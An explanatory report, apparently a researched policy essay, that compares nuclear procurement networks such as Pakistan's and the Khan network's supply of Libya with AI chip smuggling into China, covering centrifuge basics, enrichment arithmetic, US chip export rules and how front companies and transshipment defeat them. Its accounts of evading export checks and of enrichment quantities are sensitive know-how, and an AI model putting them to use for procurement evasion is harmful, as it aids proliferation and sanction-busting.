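# Nuclear procurement networks as a precedent for acquiring AI chips through front companies

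## Centrifuges, AI chips and the controls on both

A nuclear procurement network is a group of buyers, trading firms, workshops and shippers that a government uses to obtain nuclear equipment that the countries making it would not knowingly supply. Pakistan set one up in the 1970s to equip a uranium enrichment plant. Iran and Libya later acquired much of their enrichment equipment in a similar way, partly from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of Pakistan's centrifuge programme. The buyers used front companies, which look like ordinary businesses but buy goods for someone they conceal. They also used transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country, sometimes to hide their final destination. Intelligence agencies, inspectors and prosecutors eventually mapped these networks and stopped part of the trade.

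Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the processors that companies use to train and run the most capable AI systems, but some have still arrived there. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that the company had knowingly diverted its technology or broken export rules. Analysts now cite the nuclear cases as a precedent because the smuggling routes look similar. How far the precedent holds depends largely on what a buyer has to obtain, how much of it, and which checks stand in the way.

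### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and nuclear weapons typically use uranium with about 90 per cent. Enrichment, which raises that share, is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one per cent.

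A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that slightly raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium gas. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at modest temperatures, into a tall, thin cylinder called the rotor. As the rotor spins, the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate slightly towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation of gas up and down the rotor increases this separation along its length, so pipes can draw off slightly enriched gas at one end and slightly depleted gas at the other.

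A centrifuge is simple in principle but very hard to build. At working speed the rotor wall moves at several hundred metres a second. Few materials withstand the strain, so rotors are made of high-strength aluminium, carbon fibre or maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy. Flexible collars called bellows join the segments of longer rotors. The rotor stands on a small pivot bearing, and a magnetic bearing at the top keeps it upright without touching it. An electric motor turns the rotor, and a frequency converter sets the speed by changing mains current into the much higher-frequency current the motor needs. Vacuum pumps keep air out of the casing because drag would heat and slow the rotor.

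*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that the P2, a Pakistani centrifuge with a maraging steel rotor, has roughly 100 different components. A finished rotor tube has hardly any use outside a centrifuge. Many of the remaining items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons-related or military uses. Factories use frequency converters to run all sorts of motors, and vacuum pumps are common laboratory equipment. A buyer can therefore order much of a centrifuge from firms that don't know what they are helping to build.

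A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Suppose that each pass raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a fifth. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent means raising that ratio from about 0.007 to 9, a factor of about 1,250, which would take about 40 successive passes. Each machine also handles very little gas, so most stages need many machines working in parallel. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. A centrifuge programme needs so many machines that it has to order identical parts by the thousand, and it is hard to give an innocent explanation for orders of that size.

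The standard measure of the enrichment work that centrifuges perform is the separative work unit (SWU). It reflects both the amount of uranium and how far its composition changes. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, and *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each, then

SWU = *P*·V(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *W*·V(*x*<sub>W</sub>) − *F*·V(*x*<sub>F</sub>), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

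Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 separative work units (SWU), with natural uranium as feed and waste at 0.3 per cent. Twenty-five kilograms, close to the benchmark international inspectors use for one weapon, requires about 4,800 SWU. A P2 centrifuge yields about 5 SWU a year, so a thousand of them, running well, would produce the 25 kilograms in about twelve months.

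### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or its successor, the B200. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do this simultaneously, with very fast memory beside them. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The H200 runs at the same speed but has more and faster memory. Eight such chips usually sit in one server, which weighs over 100 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. Operators link hundreds or thousands of servers over a high-speed network to form a training cluster, whose chips share the work of training a single model and constantly exchange intermediate results.

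A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Chips in a real cluster might reach 40 per cent of their rated speed, at which 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a run of that size and 10,000 would need about 29. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips needed for a frontier model at that time in the thousands or even tens of thousands. Fewer or older chips could in theory do the same work, but it would take longer and cost more.

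The calculation thus resembles the one for enrichment, in which the number of machines is multiplied by their speed and running time. But a government that buys centrifuge parts must still machine, balance and assemble them, and many programmes have had trouble doing so, whereas an AI server arrives finished. Its buyer needs a building with enough power and cooling, and normally needs the chips in one place. Pooling, the use of software to make chips at separate sites work on one training run, partly relaxes the need for a single site.

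### Lists, licences and declarations

Export controls on centrifuge technology and AI chips share a basic design. A government publishes a control list that describes goods by their technical properties, such as the strength of a steel or the speed of a chip. Exporters need a licence to send listed goods to certain destinations. The application names the end user, the person or organisation that will finally use the goods. It often includes an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares what the goods are for and promises not to pass them on. Sending them to a user or country other than the one declared is called diversion.

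The lists of controlled nuclear goods come largely from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of nearly fifty governments formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The group maintains one list of items specially designed for nuclear use and, since 1992, another of dual-use goods. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each member writes them into national law and enforces them itself, so a buyer can look for the country with the laxest controls. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on most dual-use goods, including AI chips.

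Governments also publish lists of restricted buyers. A company on the US Entity List needs a licence even for goods that other companies can buy without one, and BIS often refuses. The list identifies companies by name, and a listed company can easily set up new companies under other names. BIS tried to address this in September 2025 with a rule that also covered affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

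Catch-all rules cover goods that are not on any control list. They require an exporter to get a licence for even an ordinary item if the exporter knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme. The Khan network's sales to Libya show why these rules are needed. Albright and Hinderstein observe that the manufacturing equipment was not necessarily on the nuclear dual-use list, yet it was adequate for making centrifuges.

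### The American chip rules from 2022 to December 2026

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered versions of its products with slower links for the Chinese market. BIS's revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023 and removed link speed from the test. The main measure became "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000.

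The 2023 revision also changed which buyers the controls covered. Since 17 November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the company itself is located. BIS restated it on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, evidently because it thought exporters had misunderstood it.

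For most of this period BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial. Since 15 January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has decided case by case on exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and has memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not. The policy also limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and requires the recipient to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to H200s shipped to China through a third country and to those for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

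Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). All of the chips were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia had stopped these shipments by 18 November.

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

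BIS's interim final rule also covers computing power that customers rent. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips abroad that it could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to a significant volume of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, and notes that linked data centres are counted together. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online retailers and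 social media companies are exempt.

### Why a front company gets through

Nearly all these rules depend on facts about the buyer, which the buyer usually supplies. When a server maker receives an order from a trading company in a third country, its compliance staff compare the buyer's name with the lists of barred buyers, look up where the company and its parent are headquartered, and read the end-user statement. A front company can pass all these checks. Its name is on no list because it has done nothing yet. Its registration papers are genuine and need not reveal whom it is buying for, and it declares a use that an ordinary business would have. If the order requires a licence, officials at BIS begin with much the same documents.

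The 2023 headquarters rule has the same weakness, since it catches a subsidiary that discloses its Chinese parent but misses an intermediary with no visible tie to the real customer. Catch-all rules work no better, because they bind an exporter who knows or should know the true purpose of a sale, and a front company exists to hide that purpose from honest exporters. A front company can also give a dishonest exporter an apparently legitimate customer to show investigators.

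Officials can catch a lying buyer only with a check that does not rely on the buyer's word, such as a visit to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS made about 1,000 such end-use checks in 2021 across all the goods it controls, and nine-tenths of them took place after shipment, according to the CNAS paper. Fist and Grunewald add that the bureau had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the controls depend on verifying end use after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. The November rule partly avoids the problem by requiring licences for whole countries, whoever the buyer is. Officials therefore review more orders, but the rule does not help them identify which buyers are lying.

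### The nuclear comparison and a Cold War alternative

The nuclear comparison entered the debate on chip smuggling as part of a forecast. In October 2023 Fist and Grunewald believed that independent entrepreneurs, rather than state-backed networks, were behind most of the smuggling into China, and guessed that it would amount to hundreds of chips that year, or possibly the low thousands. They expected larger and better organised efforts to follow because advanced AI would become a higher priority for the Chinese state, the gap between legal and illegal chips would widen, and the growing world stock would offer more to divert. The CNAS paper supports the first reason with "a direct analogy" to Iran and North Korea, which built their nuclear programmes by smuggling dual-use goods. The forecast of scale has held up. For 2024 the same two analysts gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled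 chips, as Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. But the analogy also depends on a state directing the trade, which growth in numbers does not establish.

Haydn Belfield, a policy researcher whom Ansari quotes, described the 2022 and 2023 rules as the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best chips. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In Kellerman's summary, they argue that AI chips, like weapons of mass destruction, must be kept from rogue actors, so governments should know where the chips are. Each chip would measure how long signals take to reach it from several known points, work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch itself off or slow down in the wrong country. They are concerned about dangerous groups of any nationality, and hope that even bitter adversaries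 would share that concern. Kellerman objects that such a system would in practice give the United States control over the world's most valuable chips, and would work only while American firms dominate their design.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno prefer a different precedent for the chip rules: CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. CoCom aimed to preserve a lead over a rival superpower that had able scientists and its own industry, a description that fits China better than Libya.

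CoCom's record is discouraging. Its control lists kept growing, and in the 1980s American officials were defending controls on personal computers sold in ordinary shops. Lind and Mastanduno see the same tendency in the chip rules, which were extended to 43 more countries in October 2023 and to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Soviet Union also evaded the controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology, bribing customs officials and setting up dummy companies much like the nuclear fronts. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within a decade. Companies in allied countries violated the controls too. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that made its submarines quieter, and Toshiba had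 agreed to the deal only after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union was held back mainly by an economy that could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained. Chinese firms can do both, so they expect the present controls to achieve less than CoCom did. CoCom also fits the contest with China better than the nuclear cases do because nobody can name a number of chips that would end the race, whereas 4,800 SWU is enough for a bomb. The nuclear cases are closer in the quantity of equipment needed. A handful of milling machines was enough to do the damage in the Toshiba affair, but a useful AI cluster, like a centrifuge cascade, takes thousands of machines, which someone has to buy, ship and house.

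## Pakistan's purchases for its enrichment plant

When Pakistan set out to enrich uranium in the mid-1970s, it lacked the industry and know-how to make centrifuges, but it had an engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked with the best European designs and knew which firms made the parts. Khan had studied metallurgy in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). His employers let him go there many times, although he had no clearance.

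### Khan in the Netherlands

Late in 1974 Khan was given German documents to translate into Dutch, and he spent 16 days with them unsupervised. They covered the G-2, the most advanced centrifuge design of the time. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO. His thesis supervisor had recommended him for the job. But in September 1974, after India's nuclear test that May, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. He was told to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more.

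Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, told Dutch investigators in 1976 that Khan had asked him in 1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, according to a report on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work in October 1975, after he had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a trade fair in Switzerland. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. A secret Dutch inquiry of July 1979 concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges and might have seen drawings of the 4M, then the newest model. The radio programme Argos (2004) obtained the inquiry's report.

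The addresses of Urenco's subcontractors were probably as useful to Pakistan as the centrifuge drawings, because Pakistan could order parts from firms that had already solved the hardest manufacturing problems for Urenco. Pakistan began buying before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about frequency converters. In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of the enrichment programme, and Khan founded the laboratory that ran it, with a plant at Kahuta.

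### The British frequency converters

Some of the plant's frequency converters, which British officials called inverters, came from Emerson Industrial Controls of Swindon, part of the American company Emerson Electric. Pakistan bought them through intermediaries, including the German company TEAM and Weargate Engineering Ltd. *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), one of a set of online summaries of the Foreign Office's file on the affair, puts the disputed contract at £1.25 million for 12 large inverters. The wording of the specifications suggested a nuclear use.

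Frank Allaun, a member of parliament, warned the Department of Trade about the inverters and raised the matter in the House of Commons in July 1978. The energy secretary, Tony Benn, told him that equipment specially designed for gas centrifuges had not needed a licence at the time of TEAM's purchase but now did (Hansard, 21 July 1978). Inverters have many other uses, so this change did not settle whether they needed a licence. The trade secretary, Edmund Dell, replied that Emerson would have needed a licence only if its goods were on the control list (Hansard, 26 July 1978).

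Officials disagreed about adding inverters to the export control list. One letter objected that licensing them would mean investigating the end use of a common industrial product, and that a refusal might only delay Pakistan because several other countries made them (Foreign Office file, p. 159). Emerson similarly argued that the buyer already had inverters from an earlier contract, trained engineers and full design information, and could have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make more (pp. 125–129). It added that cancelling would lose Emerson jobs and profits. The Foreign Office accepted that Pakistan had the technology, but concluded that delay might be the best outcome available (pp. 75–80). Emerson's argument that the buyer could have more made applies poorly to AI chips, since no ordinary electronics manufacturer could copy an H100.

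Ministers decided to require an export licence for the inverters and refuse the application. From 9 November 1978 exporters needed a licence for any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. The advice on pages 59–62 of the file was to present the requirement to Pakistan as a general control and not mention Britain's specific suspicions, for fear of damaging relations.

The control came too late for part of the order. According to Hansard for 11 July 1979, Allaun said that a third of it had already gone and that the rest stood finished in the factory. The minister who replied did not confirm or dispute the figure. A shipment had left Tilbury docks in August 1978, and an official letter (page 9 of the file) described it as a common industrial power supply unrelated to the contract. According to Hansard for 9 July 1979, when Allaun protested that the equipment had since proved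 relevant to nuclear weapons, the minister in the next government answered that he could not account for his predecessor's decision.

In 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order for inverters, explained how much it had lost on the Weargate contract, and said it was willing to supply them. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) also records that officials discussed amending the control list again but doubted that this would help much.

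### The Dutch steel tubes

Between November 1976 and September 1979, Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in Tilburg that was developing a car transmission, sent Pakistan 6,200 tubes of maraging steel. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, describes them as centrifuge casings. Breivik and Toft call them unfinished rotor tubes, which is more likely, since the rotor is the part that needs such strong steel. A company spokesman said the order had come through Pakistan's embassy in Bonn.

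The middleman was Henk Slebos, who had studied with Khan in Delft. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a campaigner's account that draws on declassified Dutch papers, describes his part in the deal. Until July 1976, Slebos was commercial director of a metalworking firm that supplied Urenco's Dutch partner. He later brought his former employer, Nico Zondag, a metal tube to treat and told him it was for ultracentrifuges. Zondag turned the work down and on 25 April 1977 reported the conversation to a Urenco security officer, with agents of the Dutch security service and the economics ministry present. The security service decided not to investigate further. Slebos took the job to Calorstat, a French firm that was also a Urenco subcontractor, where two Urenco employees came across the tubes by chance in February 1979.

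Van Doorne's managers were convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges. The economics ministry had known of the deal from the start and had warned the company against it, orally and in writing, but steel tubing did not generally need a licence. The exports stopped only in September 1979, when customs officers at Schiphol airport found that a shipment's papers did not match its contents and held 300 tubes. A year later, a law student at Tilburg made the company's name public in the university newspaper. The company's manager then said that the tubes were very common and that the firm had kept nothing secret.

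In 1984 a Dutch court cleared the company. The prosecution could not prove that anyone had developed the tubes specially for centrifuges, and the court treated whether Pakistan would use them in centrifuges as a separate question. Under a catch-all rule like those in force today, the case would have depended on what the managers knew. By the time of the ruling, Pakistan had thousands of tubes, enough for a sizable plant if its engineers could finish them.

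### From embassy orders to shell companies

FDO, Khan's former employer, also sold to Pakistan. Its sales manager made three trips there between 1976 and 1979 and briefed the Dutch security service after each one. UPI (1981) quoted sources who believed that FDO had sold nine consignments of nuclear plant material, at least one of them allegedly without a required licence.

After the affair broke in 1979, the Dutch economics ministry largely stopped this kind of direct trade. Pakistan then relied more on middlemen such as Slebos, who began to use shell companies, which are registered but have little or no business, staff or premises. In 1981 the electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders, about €364,000, to Slebos's Swiss company OPAK Intertrade, which was little more than a mailing address. OPAK sold it on to PAK Chemical in Islamabad, a front company for Khan's project.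 The tax adviser who had set up OPAK created another shell company in London to hide the route, and it became the stated destination for later Philips equipment. Slijper reports that neither the Dutch nor the British authorities acted against Philips when they found out.

Slebos was caught at Schiphol airport in October 1983 with an American oscilloscope. A Pakistani procurement officer had foreseen trouble with the licence and suggested sending the oscilloscope through a company in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates. Slebos sent the main unit that way and used a different shipper to send four boxes of related parts straight to Rawalpindi.

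The Dutch government also warned individual companies not to deal with him, which hampered his business for a time. In one case officials refused him a licence to send a Japanese lathe to the Punjab Fertilizer Company, which they suspected of buying for the nuclear programme. His lawyers later argued in court that the company had bought two identical machines directly from Japan without difficulty.

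In June 1999, after Pakistan had tested its weapons, Khan told the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* that his programme had depended mainly on offshore companies, including some in Japan and Singapore, which bought equipment and passed it on for a commission of 15 to 25 per cent. The interview appears in a history of illicit procurement at exportcontrols.info, which also describes a Pakistani middleman in Britain, Muzhar Malik, who supplied Kahuta with at least 57 tonnes of maraging steel. Khan was proud of having beaten the controls, so his account of the costs may be unreliable. If the figures are right, concealment added no more than a quarter to the price, which a government intent on nuclear weapons could easily afford.

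### Why exposure did not stop the programme

Pakistan's purchases continued after Western newspapers began naming Khan in 1978, partly because export control lists did not yet cover some of the goods it wanted. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then controlled only specifically nuclear equipment and would not have a dual-use list for more than a decade. In November 1978 Britain asked other members to control inverters, and the United States sent the first of some 300 diplomatic protests about sales to Pakistan. The National Security Archive (2011), which published the American cables, reports that a West German diplomat thought his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought significant dual-use equipment there. Sweden worried about how it could control goods that were not on the list. In 1986 the Dutch economics ministry proposed listing a type of small steel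 ball used in centrifuges, but the proposal failed.

Penalties were light. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but the conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had never properly received the summons. An appeal court reduced Slebos's one-year sentence for the oscilloscope to a six-month suspended term and a fine of about €9,000. He had testified that he had supplied Khan regularly since 1977, and that he had continued after an official warning because he was short of money and expected a fine at worst. In December 2005 a court convicted him again, for five exports to a suspected purchasing arm of Khan's laboratory, and sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended. According to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005), the Dutch authorities took up that case only after requests from Germany and the United States.

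Breivik and Toft judge that the tube order was too big to turn down, even at the risk of a quarrel with the government, and that most of the European companies that sold to Pakistan had the same motive. Governments shared some of this commercial interest. In the British file, officials weighed Emerson's export order against a delay that nobody could measure.

The United States also needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. It had cut off economic and military aid that April because of the enrichment plant, but it waived the sanctions from 1981 to 1989. In July 1982 President Reagan sent a former deputy director of the CIA to tell Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the programme. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* says that American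 officials feared publicity about the purchases could endanger the aid. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) quotes an arms control official who suspected that the State Department had influenced the outcome of a Pakistani's smuggling trial to avoid upsetting relations.

American policy towards Khan is still disputed. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said that the United States had asked the Dutch not to arrest him in 1975 and 1986 so that its intelligence services could follow him. Richard Barlow, who analysed the programme for the CIA from the mid-1980s, recalled that the Americans constantly complained about Khan and Slebos and that the Dutch government did nothing. These accounts could both be true if an American intelligence agency wanted to watch Khan while other officials wanted to stop him.

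The controls did have some effect. In a 1981 report, also published by the National Security Archive, Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called the denial of enrichment equipment "relatively successful". American protests had stopped a Swiss sale of rotors and a French sale of bellows, though 1,000 bellows had already got through. The aim was to make Pakistan produce parts it would rather have bought. Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978 but was not fully operational until 1984. It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused, because Breivik and Toft blame haste, saying that engineers under political pressure put speed before precision and centrifuges broke down. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many components as it needed, the beginning of his sales to other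 countries.

### The Business World indictment

Pakistan went on buying abroad after its 1998 tests. In January 2020, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of five men connected with Business World, a company in Rawalpindi. One lived in Pakistan, two in Canada, one in Hong Kong and one in Britain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted for Operating an International Procurement Network* alleges that between September 2014 and October 2019 they used front companies to obtain American goods for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, which works on cruise missiles and drones. Both organizations were on the US Entity List.

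According to the indictment, the front companies posed as the buyers, the end users and the source of the money, while the two Pakistani organisations received the goods and paid for them. The American suppliers therefore filed export papers that named the wrong recipient. No one applied for a licence. Prosecutors counted 38 exports from 29 American companies and did not accuse any of them of complicity.

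These remain accusations. None of the five men was in custody when the indictment was unsealed, so no court had tested the evidence. If the account is accurate, listing the two organisations had forced buyers to deceive their suppliers. Van Doorne could sell to a customer it knew, but suppliers in the United States could not lawfully ship to either organisation without a licence. The 38 alleged exports were spread over 29 companies, so most suppliers would have seen only one sale and could hardly have noticed a pattern. The Arms Control Association's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Smuggling* (2025) reports that in March 2025 American officers arrested another man, Mohammad Jawaid Aziz, as he crossed the border from Canada, on charges of running a similar network.

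### Finding buyers in trade records

Customs data may reveal a pattern that no single supplier can see. In *Trick of the Trade*, written for the American nonprofit C4ADS, Margolin and Bukharin (2020) looked for unknown Pakistani buyers by tracing the suppliers of known ones. C4ADS has since also studied the trade in AI chips.

The analysts searched more than 4 million records of shipments involving Pakistan, mostly from 2016 to 2019, for companies on the American and Japanese governments' lists of restricted buyers, allowing for variant spellings. They found 55, which had bought from 955 foreign suppliers. Adding every other Pakistani customer of those suppliers produced a network of 3,080 companies and 35,872 shipments, too many to examine one by one. So the analysts kept only the 33 suppliers that had sold to at least two of the 55, and studied what those suppliers' other Pakistani customers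 bought and which addresses they used. This left 46 companies that were on neither government's list but closely resembled the listed ones.

Of the 33 suppliers, 34 per cent were in mainland China, 18 per cent in Hong Kong, 9 per cent each in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and 6 per cent each in Germany, Italy and Singapore. Hong Kong, the Emirates and Singapore are well-known transshipment points, and Khan had named Singapore two decades earlier. The goods were also familiar: valves, milling machines, graphite powder and frequency inverters.

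One of the 33 was Sunton Tech, an electronics seller in Hong Kong that no government had listed. Trade records show that it sent at least 60 shipments in 2016 and 2017 to an alias of the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, the missile developer in the Business World case. It also sent at least ten shipments to a Pakistani company that gave the same address as the Civil Works Organization, which a German court had identified in 1993 as a purchasing agent for Khan's laboratory.

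Margolin and Bukharin also studied India, which has nuclear weapons too but has faced fewer restrictions since it won a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They used more than 40,000 public tenders to identify 222 companies that had contracts with Indian nuclear facilities outside international inspection. The companies that worked for two or more of these facilities got 92 per cent of their imports from companies in the group's member states. The contrast suggests that Pakistan uses indirect routes in response to the controls. However, the two halves of the study used different kinds of data, and China, which is a member of the group, was a major supplier to both countries.

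None of this proves that a particular sale was illegal. Customs descriptions are too vague to show whether a valve or an inverter meets the technical threshold for control, and licence records are not public, so an outsider can seldom tell whether the exporter had permission. Sharing a supplier is also weak evidence, because a large dealer in industrial parts could easily sell to two listed companies and to hundreds of innocent ones. The authors therefore call the 46 companies high-risk but do not accuse any of them of breaking the law. The method also misses goods smuggled past customs, and it needs some known buyers to start from, which governments had decades to list in Pakistan's case.

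## The Khan network's centrifuge plant for Libya

By the mid-1980s Khan was ordering more components than Pakistan needed. His laboratory was also replacing its first production centrifuge, the aluminium-rotor P1, with the more advanced P2, so it had used P1s to spare. Khan began selling the surplus, and Iran became his first major customer in 1987. Albright and Hinderstein report that by the late 1990s his network was offering equipment for making weapons-grade uranium, together with instructions for building a bomb. They think he wanted the money but also had pan-Islamic sympathies and resented Western controls on nuclear technology.

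In the late 1980s, Khan and his colleagues published journal articles with details of centrifuge assembly that Western governments kept secret, and the articles may have served as advertisements. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary told Iraqi intelligence officers that Khan could supply a bomb design, help with enrichment, and buy materials in Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they later said they never received. UN inspectors found the Iraqi memos in 1995. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

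Much of the later trade ran through Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan who managed his family's computer business, SMB Group, in Dubai. In the mid-1980s he sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory and met the Europeans who supplied it. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) is the fullest account of how the network operated, but much of it repeats what Tahir told detectives about other people. He described a group of middlemen with no fixed hierarchy.

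### What Libya ordered

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether governments are using nuclear material for weapons, later reconstructed Libya's purchases. Its last report on them, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), traces them back to January 1984, when Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. The official declined because Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. A foreign expert was already helping Libyan technicians design a centrifuge of their own, but they had not built a working one by the time he left in 1992.

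Talks with Khan resumed in 1989, and in January 1991 Libya received some P1 drawings and parts. Libyan officials thought these were poor value for money. The 1992 UN embargo blocked the rest of the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and took some.

Libya revived its programme in July 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P1s, which Pakistan had retired, and most of the components for 200 more. Its engineers got a single machine working by October 2000 and then began to build cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. They had completed none of these by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment to another site for security reasons.

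In September 2000 Libya received two sample P2 centrifuges from Pakistan, one without the surface coating that protects against corrosive uranium gas. Libya then ordered 5,000 P2s, later raised to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and electrical drives for a complete plant. Albright and Hinderstein date the order to the late 1990s. The IAEA's later date is probably more reliable, since its inspectors examined payment and shipping papers. But a South African workshop had begun work on the piping early in 2000, so the network was evidently preparing a plant before Libya had settled its size.

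Each centrifuge had roughly 100 components, so the order came to about a million parts. Libya also bought a machine shop, code-named Workshop 1001, to make replacements and perhaps more centrifuges. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also supplied documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein write that the design was apparently for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, that the documents included almost all the drawings, and that the warhead was too large for Libya's missiles. Libya told the IAEA that it had never acted on the documents.

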